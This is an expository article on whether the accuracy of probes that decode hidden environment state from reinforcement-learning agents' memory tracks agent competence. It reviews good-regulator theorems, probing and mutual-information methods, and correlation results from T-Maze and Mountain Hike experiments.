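# How probe accuracy tracks agent competence across training, scale and seeds

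## What do probe accuracy and agent competence measure?

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a computer program, called an agent. At each step the agent receives an observation from its environment and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that it collects more reward. Most current agents are neural networks, and anything such an agent has learned about its environment is in the network's weights and in its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a fact about the environment from those activations.

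In 1970 the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby published a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The graded good-regulator claim is that the better an agent performs, the more accurate its internal model of its environment must be. Testing whether this is true requires one number for performance and another for the internal model, and both are easy to misinterpret.

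### A corridor with a cue

The T-Maze is about the smallest environment in which the question makes sense. An agent starts at one end of a corridor and sees a cue, "up" or "down", that indicates which of two arms at the far end holds the treasure. It walks to the junction and turns into one of the arms. After the first step it observes only "corridor", and at the far end only "junction". *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) uses a version in which the reward is 4 for the correct arm and −0.1 for the wrong arm or for bumping into a wall.

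Return is the total reward of an episode, usually discounted by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.98 and a corridor of 50 steps, a perfect run earns 4 × 0.98^50, or about 1.46. An agent that walks straight to the junction and chooses a direction at random averages about 0.71. Competence is return divided by the best achievable return, so this agent has a competence of 0.49. Regret is the best achievable return minus the agent's return, here 0.75.

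"Regret" also commonly means a total over training. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) adds up the shortfalls of every policy that a learner plays over its training episodes, which measures how much reward was lost during learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) instead assigns a regret to one fixed setting of the network's weights. A claim about what an agent contains at a given moment requires the regret of one fixed policy.

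Random play can achieve a large share of the best possible success rate, so an agent's competence has to be compared with that baseline. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, studies agents that steer a small hidden machine by choosing some of its input symbols, while chance supplies the others. Allchin knows the machine exactly and can therefore compute the best achievable success rate by working backwards from the last step. On the parity task, where the agent wins if the number of 1s ends up even, random play reaches 0.67 of the optimum. On a task of counting in threes, it reaches 0.48. A parity agent at 0.80 of the optimum has therefore covered only about two fifths of the distance from random play to optimal play.

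The corridor is hard because it is partially observable, meaning that one observation does not determine which state the environment is in. The hidden environment state is everything that affects what happens next but is missing from the current observation, such as the treasure's side once the cue is out of view. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, prove a bound for such choices. If K branches are equally likely to be right and the agent's memory can take M values, the agent chooses correctly with probability at most M/K (or 1, if M exceeds K), because each memory value can point to only one branch. An agent without memory (M = 1) therefore chooses correctly at a two-way junction with probability at most one half. In their experiments on a single corridor, a network without memory succeeded in 50% of episodes and one with recurrent memory in 100%.

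The ideal summary of the past is the belief, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed and done so far. Bayes' rule updates it after each action a and observation o′:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and O gives the probability of observing o′ in s′. In the plain corridor, the belief assigns probability 1 to one state. If the agent's moves sometimes take it to the wrong position, the belief spreads over neighbouring positions, because every stretch of corridor looks the same. The agent needs nothing else from its history to act well, since two histories with the same belief have the same best actions.

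Computing a belief requires the rules of the environment, which a learning agent does not have. A recurrent network instead keeps a memory state, a vector of activations that it updates at each step from the latest action and observation. Belief updates and memory updates both combine an old summary with new evidence to produce a new summary. This similarity led Lambrechts and colleagues to look for beliefs inside trained memory states.

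### How a probe works, and what its score hides

To probe an agent, researchers freeze its weights and let it play some episodes. At every step they record its memory state and the true value of the hidden variable, which is available from the simulator but not shown to the agent. They fit the probe on part of these records and test it on the rest, without changing the agent. The probe is usually linear, meaning it takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold.

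A probe must be tested on different episodes from the ones it was fitted on. Neighbouring steps of one episode share a cue and have nearly the same activations, so a probe fitted on step 20 could get step 21 right just by identifying the episode. Allchin fits on 70 per cent of episodes and tests on the other 30, while Shchendrigin and colleagues fit on 75 per cent and test on 25.

Raw accuracy on the test episodes still says little by itself. Suppose a probe names the hidden state correctly 74 per cent of the time, but one state is so common that always naming it would be right 54 per cent of the time. The probe gap, accuracy minus the accuracy of that constant guess, is 0.20. A perfect probe would have a gap of 0.46. Recovery divides the one by the other:

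recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority) = 0.20 / 0.46 ≈ 0.43

So 0.74 is less than half of the way, though it looks like three quarters. These figures are realistic, since the mean probe gap was 0.20 against a ceiling of about 0.46 for one of the training methods Allchin tried on parity.

The correction can change a published comparison. *CORA* (2026) probes two kinds of agent for whether the object they must find is a ball or a key, and reports accuracies of 98.8 per cent for one and 80.2 per cent for the other. Balls were the target in 516 of 1,000 environments. If the test portion had the same mix, the recoveries are about 0.98 and 0.59, which are about twice as far apart as the accuracies. Recovery also depends on the number of possible answers. An accuracy of 0.60 is a recovery of 0.20 on a cue with two equally common values, but 0.59 on which of 51 equally common corridor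 cells the agent occupies. Some studies report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each true value, which also gives a constant guess no extra credit for picking the most common answer.

The constant guess is the weakest baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) recounts that researchers also compare probes with probes fitted to scrambled labels or to untrained networks, and that probes on untrained networks can do surprisingly well. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), for example, a linear probe did not reliably reconstruct beliefs better from trained transformers than from an untrained one.

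On-policy probing tests the probe on episodes that the agent itself plays, while off-policy probing uses episodes from some other fixed behaviour, often random play. The difference matters most when comparing agents of unequal skill, because a skilled agent steers the environment into a few good states and so changes the mix of answers. For example, if training raised the majority share from 0.54 to 0.80 and probe accuracy from 0.74 to 0.86, recovery would fall from 0.43 to 0.30 despite the higher accuracy. Off-policy probing holds the mix steady, but it tests the agent in situations it may seldom meet.

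### Counting bits instead of right answers

Mutual information avoids the choice between a linear probe and a more flexible one. It measures how many bits one variable carries about another, whatever the form of their relation:

I(h; z) = Σ p(h, z) log₂ [ p(h, z) / (p(h) p(z)) ]

The mutual information between the memory state h and the hidden variable z is zero when the two are independent. When h fixes z completely, it equals the whole uncertainty of z, which is 1 bit for a fair two-valued cue. Belinkov notes that training a probe can be seen as estimating this quantity, but probe accuracy is on a different scale. If a probe guesses a fair cue correctly 74 per cent of the time, with errors spread evenly, its guesses carry only 0.17 bits about the cue. Since the guesses come from the memory state, the state must carry at least that much and may carry more.

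Mutual information can't be computed directly for vectors of activations, so Lambrechts and colleagues estimate it with a separate neural network, T. T receives pairs of memory state and belief, some from the same moment and others shuffled, and learns to give the genuine pairs higher scores. It is trained to maximise the mean of T over genuine pairs minus the logarithm of the mean of e^T over shuffled ones. When the means are exact, this quantity is a lower bound on the true mutual information, so a low estimate may mean either that the memory state holds little information about the belief or that T was poor at finding it.

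The mutual information estimates can be checked in the 50-step corridor. The maze has 51 non-terminal cells and two layouts, hence 102 states, and a perfect agent visits them equally often, so its belief can carry at most log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits about the state. The estimates for the best agents were around 6.5 bits, close to the maximum. Larger environments don't allow the same check. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound computed from N samples cannot exceed about 2 ln N + 5 nats if it is to hold with high confidence for any distribution. For the 10,000 samples used in the corridor, this limit is about 34 bits, well above the 6.67-bit maximum, but it would matter in an environment where the belief could carry far more information.

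A total in bits also doesn't show which facts the agent has stored, so more information need not mean more competence. Of the 6.67 bits in the corridor, one is the cue and the other 5.67 are position. An agent that stored only the cue could collect the full return, since the junction is visible on arrival. An agent that kept an exact count of its steps but lost the cue would store more than five times as many bits and have to guess at the junction. Position still has some use to the networks in this experiment, because they learn to predict discounted return, which depends on the distance left to walk.

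### Decodable, present and used

A fact is linearly decodable if it can be read from a weighted sum of the activations, and present if any function of the activations could recover it. Linear decodability is therefore the stricter condition. For example, two activations might have the same sign when the cue was "up" and opposite signs when it was "down", with all four sign combinations equally common. The cue is then fully present, but a linear probe on those two activations does no better than chance.

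The way an agent encodes information can also change. Shchendrigin and colleagues trained agents on a chain of corridors, each with its own cue, and probed the recurrent memory for the cue of the previous corridor. A probe fitted on corridors of length 20 scored 0.52 on corridors of length 50, which is chance. A new probe fitted at length 50 scored 0.98, so the memory still held the cue but encoded it differently.

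That old cue was also useless, because the task never depends on the previous corridor once a new one begins. Yet the memory state kept the previous cue almost perfectly, even when the experimenters held the current cue fixed so that the probe could not infer one from the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls such information "leftover". An agent uses a fact if changing the part of its activations that holds the fact would change its actions. No probe score can establish this, so testing it requires an experiment that edits the activations.

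A probe can also be right when the model is wrong. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), language models traced a variable through short Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one at 5.8 to 9.3 times the chance rate.

A probe may also be reading something other than what its label names. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) illustrates this with grammatical categories that a probe could predict from the identity of the word. In the corridor, an agent that always walks straight ahead is at cell 20 exactly when 20 steps have passed, so a probe for position could succeed even if the agent's activations encode only the number of steps taken.

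### Three ways to compare agents

A trend requires more than one probe score, so researchers compare agents across training, scale or seeds. Each kind of comparison lets different things vary.

One way to compare probe accuracy with competence is to follow a single run through its checkpoints, the copies of the network saved during training. The architecture, task and random starting point stay the same, while the weights change and, with on-policy probing, so do the situations the agent encounters. Lambrechts and colleagues estimate return and mutual information side by side in this way. The probe has to be refitted at each checkpoint because the network changes. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* found that, during reinforcement learning, a probe fitted at the start lost more accuracy than probes refitted along the way. The weakness of this comparison is that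 much besides the memory state improves with training, and two quantities that both rise will correlate whether or not one depends on the other.

Comparing networks of different sizes trained on the same task raises other difficulties. A larger network can have more room to store the hidden state, but its size also affects how easily training succeeds. A wider layer gives the probe more inputs, so the probe grows with the layer.

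The most controlled comparison is between runs that differ only in their seed, the random starting point of training. Such runs share the same task, architecture, size and training budget, but can still end very differently. On a single corridor, one architecture that Shchendrigin and colleagues tested averaged a success rate of 0.80 over five seeds, with a standard error of 0.12. Three perfect runs and two that choose at random at the junction would give these figures. If the graded claim holds for this task, a probe for the cue should distinguish the successful runs from the guessing ones.

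## What would a graded good-regulator theorem predict?

To support the graded claim, a theorem would have to relate an agent's regret to how much information about its environment the agent must contain. The original good-regulator theorem includes neither quantity. It applies only to perfect regulators, and its definition of a model is so loose that an agent that ignores its environment can count as one. Several later theorems include both quantities, but each covers only some of the agents that researchers train and probe.

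### The 1970 theorem and its repair

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, describe regulation with three sets. S contains the events in the system, R the regulator's possible responses, and Z the outcomes. A fixed rule determines the outcome from the event and the response, and a regulator is a table of probabilities p(r | s). The regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby preferred entropy to an average error because it also works for outcomes without a numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

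To prove the theorem, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes answers event s with a response that leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes with one that leads to z₂. Moving a little probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome for each event. If several responses lead to that outcome, the regulator can always use the same one. The simplest optimal regulator is then a function from S to R, and this function is the "model" of the title. Conant and Ashby add that other optimal regulators can exist but are needlessly complex.

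An agent in the corridor that always takes the upward turn at the junction, whatever the cue, can be an optimal regulator under the theorem. If Z records which arm the agent enters, the entropy of Z is zero, and the agent's fixed response counts as a model because a constant function is still a function. Its competence is 0.49, the same as for random turning. Having Z record the reward instead doesn't separate good agents from bad ones, because the entropy is zero both for an agent that always finds the treasure and for one that always enters the wrong arm. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that the theorem shows only that the policy is deterministic, which they do not regard as meaningful evidence of a model.

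The regulator in the 1970 setting also needs no memory, because it responds to s directly. In Wentworth's 2021 repair, the regulator first receives information X about the system and keeps only a summary, M. A second input, Y, then determines which of many games it must play, and it aims to maximise expected utility. Suppose that for any two different beliefs about the system, the best strategies differ in at least one game. A regulator that stored the same M for both beliefs would play that game the same way in both cases, so it could not play optimally in both. M must therefore distinguish every pair of beliefs. If M also contains no more information than optimal play requires, it is equivalent to the belief, up to relabelling.

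A constant policy no longer qualifies, because different games require different actions. The repair also explains why an agent in the plain corridor need not track its position. The corridor has only one game, and the best action in it is the same whatever the agent believes about its position. However, Wentworth's argument still covers only optimal regulators, so it doesn't apply to an agent that earns 90 per cent of the best return.

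The same is true of the more general version in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, by Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025). They treat agent and environment as two coupled machines and let an observer choose a "good set" of joint states. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty region that the coupled system never leaves once inside. They take the agent's belief, when it is in a given internal state, to be the set of environment states that can accompany that state within the region. They prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and observes, so an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model. The model may be trivial, as with a doorstop, which has one internal state and so one belief that never changes. The theorem also has no degrees of regulation, since a system either stays in the region for ever or does not.

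### Bits of information and bits of control

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, obtained a graded result by comparing controllers that do and do not use information about the system. An open-loop controller acts independently of the system's state X, as a hand brake does. A closed-loop controller first gathers some information, equal to the mutual information I(X; C) between the system's state and the controller's state C. The measure of success is the drop in the entropy of the system's state, and the two kinds of control satisfy

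ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open, maximum) + I(X; C)

Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what the best open-loop controller could remove.

A longer paper by the same two researchers, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, uses the example of a controller that can flip a binary digit or leave it alone. Suppose the digit starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability and the controller should set it to 0. An open-loop controller removes no uncertainty, because flipping a random digit leaves it random. A controller that knows the digit removes the whole bit of uncertainty. If a controller reads the digit correctly only 74 per cent of the time, the digit ends at 0 in 74 per cent of cases, which leaves 0.83 bits of uncertainty. The controller has removed 0.17 bits, which is all the information its reading carried about the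 digit, so it has done as well as the bound allows.

The inequality implies that a controller's performance sets a lower bound on its information about the system. Any controller that removes 0.17 bits more entropy than the best open-loop controller must have at least 0.17 bits of information about the system. Performance doesn't set an upper bound, since a controller could have complete information about the digit and still flip it at random.

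The bound doesn't settle the question for reinforcement learning, for two reasons. It applies to a single closed-loop action, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) makes explicit, while a trained agent acts many times in an episode. Like the 1970 theorem, it also measures success by entropy, so a controller that always sets the digit to 1 does as well as one that always sets it to 0.

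*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Let Δ be how many bits shorter the shortest description of the world's output is when the regulator is on than when it is off. Let M(W:R) be the number of bits saved by describing the world and regulator together rather than separately. Ruffini proves that, under a prior that favours short programs, the probability of a particular pair of world and regulator given the output is at most a constant times 2^(M(W:R) − Δ). This upper bound halves with each bit by which M(W:R) falls short of Δ.

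Ruffini's result is graded, but it concerns which explanations an observer should favour. It does not imply that every successful regulator shares Δ bits with its world, and Ruffini does not claim that the regulator contains a replica of the world's dynamics. The theorem assumes a deterministic system. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so anyone applying the theorem to data has to use the length of a compressed file instead.

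### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Theorems that start from regret come closer to what researchers measure in trained agents. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes one decision after observing some of its environment's variables. The experimenter changes the environment, for example by forcing a variable to a fixed value, or by choosing at random between several such changes. The agent knows which change or mixture of changes applies and chooses a policy for it. If its regret is at most δ under every mixture, its policies determine an approximate causal model, which consists of a graph of which variables influence which and the associated probabilities. The errors in those probabilities are zero when δ = 0 and grow linearly with δ while δ is small.

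A simple case shows where the linearity comes from. Suppose change A makes the first action better than the second by a, while change B makes the second better than the first by b. If A occurs with probability q and B otherwise, and the agent must act without seeing which occurred, the first action is better on average by qa − (1 − q)b. An optimal agent switches actions where this difference is zero, at q* = b/(a + b), so the switching point determines the ratio of a to b. An agent with regret of at most δ can choose the worse action only where the difference is at most δ, so its switching point lies within δ/(a + b) of q*, and halving δ halves this possible error.

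Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a causal model with small error ε can be used to find policies whose regret grows linearly with ε. An agent that has such a model may still plan badly with it, because the converse shows only that these policies can be found. The necessity theorem does not apply to most reinforcement learning, because it assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables on which its utility depends. An agent in a corridor, for example, changes its own position with every step. The theorem also requires that changes to the environment can alter the best policy. When regret is above zero, the recovered graph may miss weak causal links.

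Richens and colleagues extend the approach to agents that act over many steps. Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and the depth n is the largest number of sub-goals in sequence. The failure rate δ is at most 0.04 if, on every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 96 per cent as often as the best possible policy. From the choices of such an agent one can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

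|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition with P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.04, the bound is √(0.5/8.64) ≈ 0.24 at depth 10 and √(0.5/47.04) ≈ 0.10 at depth 50.

The estimate of P, the probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state, comes from offering the agent choices between incompatible goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a version in which the agent must attempt the same action in the same state n times. Its first move commits it to reaching the next state either at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, and it switches near k = nP. Close to that point both options are about equally likely to succeed, so an agent with a low failure rate can still switch a little too early or too late. The switch can be off by about the standard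 deviation of the number of attempts that reach the state, √(nP(1 − P)). Dividing by n gives an error in P that shrinks with the square root of the depth.

Goal depth affects this bound far more than the failure rate does. An optimal agent has a bound of 0.24 at depth 10, while an agent that succeeds only half as often has a bound of 0.14 at depth 50. For large n and small δ, Richens and colleagues give a sharper rate, of order δ/√n + 1/n, in which the failure rate matters more. But comparing agents by their return on one short task still leaves out goal depth, the variable with the most influence in the theorem.

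Rare events are another exception. For P = 0.01, depth 50 and a failure rate of 0.04, the error can be as large as 0.02, so the theorem does not require the agent to know that the transition ever happens. Agents that pursue only immediate results also need no model of the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for every goal achievable in one step, whatever value between 0 and 1 a transition probability takes, so nobody can infer anything about that probability from the policy's choices.

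The researchers tested the theorem in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records made them more competent. For each record length, the researchers found the greatest depth n at which the agents' mean regret was no more than 0.04. The extracted model's mean error, taken over ten retrainings with different records of the same length, fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. It also varied with the agents' mean regret on goals of depth 50. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the worst-case guarantee did not apply to any of them, but the extracted models still had low average error. The experiment is good evidence that the extraction works outside the theorem's assumptions. It is weaker evidence that competence requires the model, because a longer record also contains more information about the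 transitions, which could improve both the agent's competence and the extracted model's accuracy.

A probe measures something different from what this theorem constrains. The extraction method recovers knowledge from an agent's responses to many goals, and that knowledge may be in the network's weights without all being present in its activations at any one step. Conversely, Richens and colleagues point out that probing may find knowledge their method misses, such as an accurate model in an agent that plans badly. The largest gap is that their proof assumes a fully observed environment, which leaves open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables.

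### What memory must keep apart

Nayebi addresses that question with a family of bets. Each test pairs a sequence of actions with an event that may follow, such as turning up and finding the treasure. The agent bets for or against the event before the actions take place. If the event has probability p given the agent's history, the margin of the bet is |p − ½|. With a margin of 0.25, the right bet wins 75 per cent of the time and the wrong one 25 per cent. An agent that always makes the wrong bet then has a regret of 2/3, which is the fraction of the achievable success rate it loses. For a general margin m, its regret is 4m/(1 + 2m).

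Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the event has a probability of at least 0.75 after one and at most 0.25 after the other. An agent aliases these histories if it has the same memory state after both. It must then bet the same way after both, or with the same odds if it randomises, so its chances of betting wrongly after the two histories add up to 1. Each wrong bet has a regret of at least 2/3, so the agent's regret, averaged over the two histories, is at least 1/3.

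Nayebi's Theorem 5 turns this into a bound on a whole agent. A pair of histories and a test are drawn at random from the distribution on which the agent's regret is measured. The witnessed aliasing is the probability that the two histories share a memory state and that the test calls for opposite bets with the required margin. When the margin is 0.25, average regret is at least one third of this probability. An agent with an average regret of 0.05 therefore has a witnessed aliasing of at most 0.15, and a regret of 0.01 lowers that limit to 0.03.

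The strength of this guarantee depends on the tests. If half of all draws call for opposite bets, an agent with a regret of 0.05 can alias at most 30 per cent of them. If only a tenth of draws do, the witnessed aliasing cannot exceed 0.10 whatever the regret, so a regret of 0.05 rules out nothing. An agent can succeed at all its tasks without keeping two histories apart if none of those tasks treats them differently.

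To bet optimally, an agent only has to know whether each probability is above or below one half, not its exact value. Nayebi constructs environments with four hidden states in which every best bet is the same although some of the probabilities differ. An agent could therefore make these bets optimally even if a probe for its exact belief found very little.

Finer tasks do require finer information. Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With K evenly spaced lotteries, Nayebi recovers the event's probability from the agent's choices with a mean squared error of at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where δ is the average regret. Ten lotteries and a regret of 0.005 give a bound of 0.0125, or a typical error of at most about 0.11. With only one lottery, the bound is 0.25 even at zero regret, so the agent could again know only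 which side of the bet is better.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that translates directly into probe accuracy. Their environment has several versions, called domains, and the agent isn't told which one it is in. In two of these domains, every sufficiently good policy reaches the same observed state, the bottleneck, with probability at least ρ. The two domains share no good actions at the bottleneck, and in each domain the good actions are worth at least g more than any others. The agent's choice depends only on its memory state and its goal.

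If the agent chooses a bad action at the bottleneck with probability w, it loses at least ργᵗgw of its expected return, where t is the time of arrival and γ the discount factor. This loss can't exceed the agent's total regret ε in that domain. Hence w is at most η = ε/(ργᵗg), the normalised error term. In the first domain, the agent's memory leads it to that domain's good actions with probability at least 1 − η₁. In the second domain, it leads to those same actions with probability at most η₂. The two distributions of memory states must therefore differ, and their total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of memory states, satisfies

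TV ≥ 1 − η₁ − η₂

A classifier that names the domain from the memory state answers "first" on some set A of states. If both domains are equally common, its accuracy is ½[P₁(A) + 1 − P₂(A)]. The best choice of A makes P₁(A) − P₂(A) equal to TV, so the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. With both error terms at 0.1, TV is at least 0.8 and the best accuracy is at least 0.9. Chance accuracy is 0.5, so the best possible recovery equals TV. For example, when the best accuracy is 0.9, the best recovery is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8.

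The agent's own action already works as a probe of this quality, since guessing the domain from the action at the bottleneck would be right at least 90 per cent of the time in this example. The theorem adds that the information is in memory, by ruling out the current observation as its source.

The bound needs care in application because Yamin and colleagues measure regret separately in each domain against the best policy for that domain, which compares the agent with one that knows the hidden domain. If an agent can find out the domain only by trying something, any reward lost in the trial counts as regret. If it has no evidence before the bottleneck, its memory cannot differ between the domains, and no agent can come close enough to the informed optimum for the bound to apply. This happens on the first visit to the fork in ForkWorld, the gridworld that Yamin and colleagues built to test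 their theorem, and their probes scored at chance on that visit.

Another theorem in the paper concerns decoding the environment's local dynamics from memory. It assumes that memory suffices to predict the values of auxiliary goals, which are designed to reveal the immediate effect of each action. Good performance on the original goals does not guarantee that this assumption holds, so the decoder theorem supports the graded claim less than the separation theorem does.

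### A floor under the data

The argument of Yamin and colleagues also applies to the 50-step corridor. Suppose an agent always walks straight to the junction and turns into the wrong arm with probability w. With rewards of 4 for the correct arm and −0.1 for the wrong one, its competence is 1 − 1.025w. Since "junction" looks the same under both cues, the agent must use memory to turn correctly, so the best possible probe for the cue has an accuracy of at least 1 − w. This lower bound rises with competence as follows.

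| Competence | Lowest possible accuracy of the best probe | Lowest possible recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 (random turning) | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A probe at any earlier point along the corridor should meet the same floor, because the corridor gives no second hint about the treasure. If the memory state lost the cue at step 20, the agent could not regain it by step 50.

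The floor is unusually strict in this example because the agent always reaches the junction and nearly all of its reward depends on one choice. If good policies were only guaranteed to reach the decisive state half the time, the same regret would allow twice the error there. The floor disappears when the two error terms add up to 1 or more. In most environments, a theorem of this type will therefore restrict only agents with near-maximum return, and we can learn little from it about the early stages of training.

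An agent can store more information than the floor requires. It may remember the cue perfectly and still turn at random, or turn the wrong way every time. It may also store facts that the task never rewards it for knowing, as the best agents in Lambrechts and colleagues' experiments did with their position in the corridor.

For this reason, a correlation coefficient is a poor test of the graded claim. Suppose three straight-walking agents have competences of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and true recoveries of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The correlation is perfect, but all three are far below the floor, which is 0.61 for the first and higher for the others. Suppose instead that three agents have competences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and recoveries of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.85. The correlation is strongly negative, but every agent satisfies the theorem. A study can also find no correlation if all its agents remember the cue and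 differ only in how well they act on it.

The most informative part of the plot is the corner where return is high and information is low. The theorems require this corner to be empty for any distinction that the task makes necessary. Testing this requires agents that perform well, since those with poor returns add little, and a variable they can't do without. In the plain corridor, the cue is such a variable but position is not.

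A point in that corner would show that one of the links between the theorem and the measurement had failed, not that the mathematics was wrong. The probe may be too simple, because the theorems set a minimum on information in any form, and a linear probe reads only some forms. If the network computes its choice between the arms directly from a weighted sum of the memory state, that sum, with a suitable threshold, is a linear probe that meets the minimum. This is not guaranteed for networks with further layers between memory and action.

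Alternatively, the agent may have stored the information outside its memory. In a corridor several cells wide, it could walk along one wall after "up" and along the other after "down". If it could observe its position, it could then use that at the junction to decide which way to turn. A probe of the memory state in the middle of the corridor could find nothing even though the agent succeeded every time. Yamin and colleagues exclude this by requiring the same observed state at the bottleneck in both domains. An experiment has to exclude it through the design of the environment.

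## Does hidden state become easier to decode as return rises during training?

As agents learn, their memory states carry more information about the hidden state of the environment. Lambrechts and colleagues estimated both return and this information throughout training, and found a positive correlation in every combination of five partially observable tasks and five types of recurrent network. This is weaker support for the graded good-regulator claim than it seems, because an agent could act optimally in their mazes with about a fifth of the information that the best networks held. The timing also varies between studies. Some facts are decodable before training begins, and some information keeps accumulating after return levels off.

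### Mazes and mountains

The agents learn by recurrent Q-learning. A network reads the history of observations and actions one step at a time and outputs, for each available action, an estimate Q of the best discounted return that can follow it. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, except that during training it follows an exploratory policy on about a fifth of its steps. After each episode the network makes ten adjustments. Each one moves Q(η, a), the estimate for action a after history η, towards the target

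y = r + γ × max Q(η′, a′)

Here r is the reward that followed, η′ is the history one step later, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The training loss is the squared difference between y and Q(η, a). It does not include beliefs or hidden states, so any information about them in the memory state is a by-product of predicting return.

A recurrent cell is the rule a recurrent network uses to update its memory. Lambrechts and colleagues compared the long short-term memory (LSTM), the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the minimal gated unit (MGU) and two bistable cells designed for long-lasting memory (BRC and nBRC). They trained each cell four times on each task.

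Three of the tasks are T-Mazes, with corridors of 50, 100 and 50 steps. In the third, the agent has a 30 per cent chance of moving in a random direction on each step. The other two tasks are set on a mountain. In Mountain Hike, the agent starts near one corner of a square map and must reach the top, near the opposite corner. It observes only a noisy reading of its altitude relative to the top. Its reward at each step is its true relative altitude, which is negative, so it does best to climb quickly and keep to the crests. In Varying Mountain Hike, the agent also starts facing north, east, south or west at random. It does not observe its orientation and has to work it out from how the altitude changes as it moves.

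At intervals during training, the researchers let the current agent play without exploration and recorded its return. They also collected pairs of memory state and belief from random steps of these episodes, and a second network estimated the mutual information between the two. Bayes' rule gives the exact belief in the mazes. On the mountain, where position is continuous, they approximated the belief with a particle filter, which moves a set of possible states with each action and gives more weight to those that best fit the latest altitude reading.

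### Return and information rise together

Each pair of numbers in the table gives the linear and rank correlations between return and estimated information across checkpoints. The linear correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. The rank correlation measures how well the order of the checkpoints by information matches their order by return.

| Task | All cells pooled | LSTM | GRU | BRC | nBRC | MGU |
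|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.85 / 0.60 | 0.87 / 0.54 | 0.93 / 0.40 | 0.92 / 0.50 |
| T-Maze, 100 steps | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.36 / 0.60 | 0.62 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.51 | 0.65 / 0.46 | 0.63 / 0.55 |
| T-Maze, 50 steps, random moves | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.29 / 0.37 | 0.80 / 0.66 | 0.72 / 0.51 | 0.74 / 0.47 | 0.62 / 0.65 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 / 0.30 | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.62 / 0.14 | 0.43 / 0.28 | 0.59 / 0.43 | 0.55 / 0.26 |
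| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.45 / 0.37 | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.37 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.23 |

All 50 coefficients for single cells are positive, but the highest ones make the relation look closer than it is. In the 50-step maze, the nBRC has a linear correlation of 0.93 but a rank correlation of only 0.40. A gap like this can arise when early checkpoints have low return and little information, while later ones have high return and much more information. The distance between these two groups makes the linear coefficient high. Almost every agent in the later group earns close to the maximum return, so their order by return is mostly noise, which lowers the rank coefficient.

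In Varying Mountain Hike, the linear correlation coefficient pooled across cells is 0.60, higher than that of any individual cell except the LSTM. The pooled coefficient partly reflects differences between architectures, because the LSTM and the BRC had both lower returns and less information than the other cells.

The coefficients also rest on few independent cases, because each combination of cell and task has only four runs and neighbouring checkpoints of a run share most of their training. A later section examines what else could make the two quantities rise together, including the limit that an agent's visited states place on its mutual information, and describes Lambrechts and colleagues' check with off-policy histories.

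Some details of the training curves are stronger evidence of a link between return and information than a shared upward trend. In the 100-step maze, the MGU overtakes the BRC in average return after about 2,000 episodes, and it also overtakes it in information. The LSTM, which struggled to reach a high return in all three mazes, also had the least information there.

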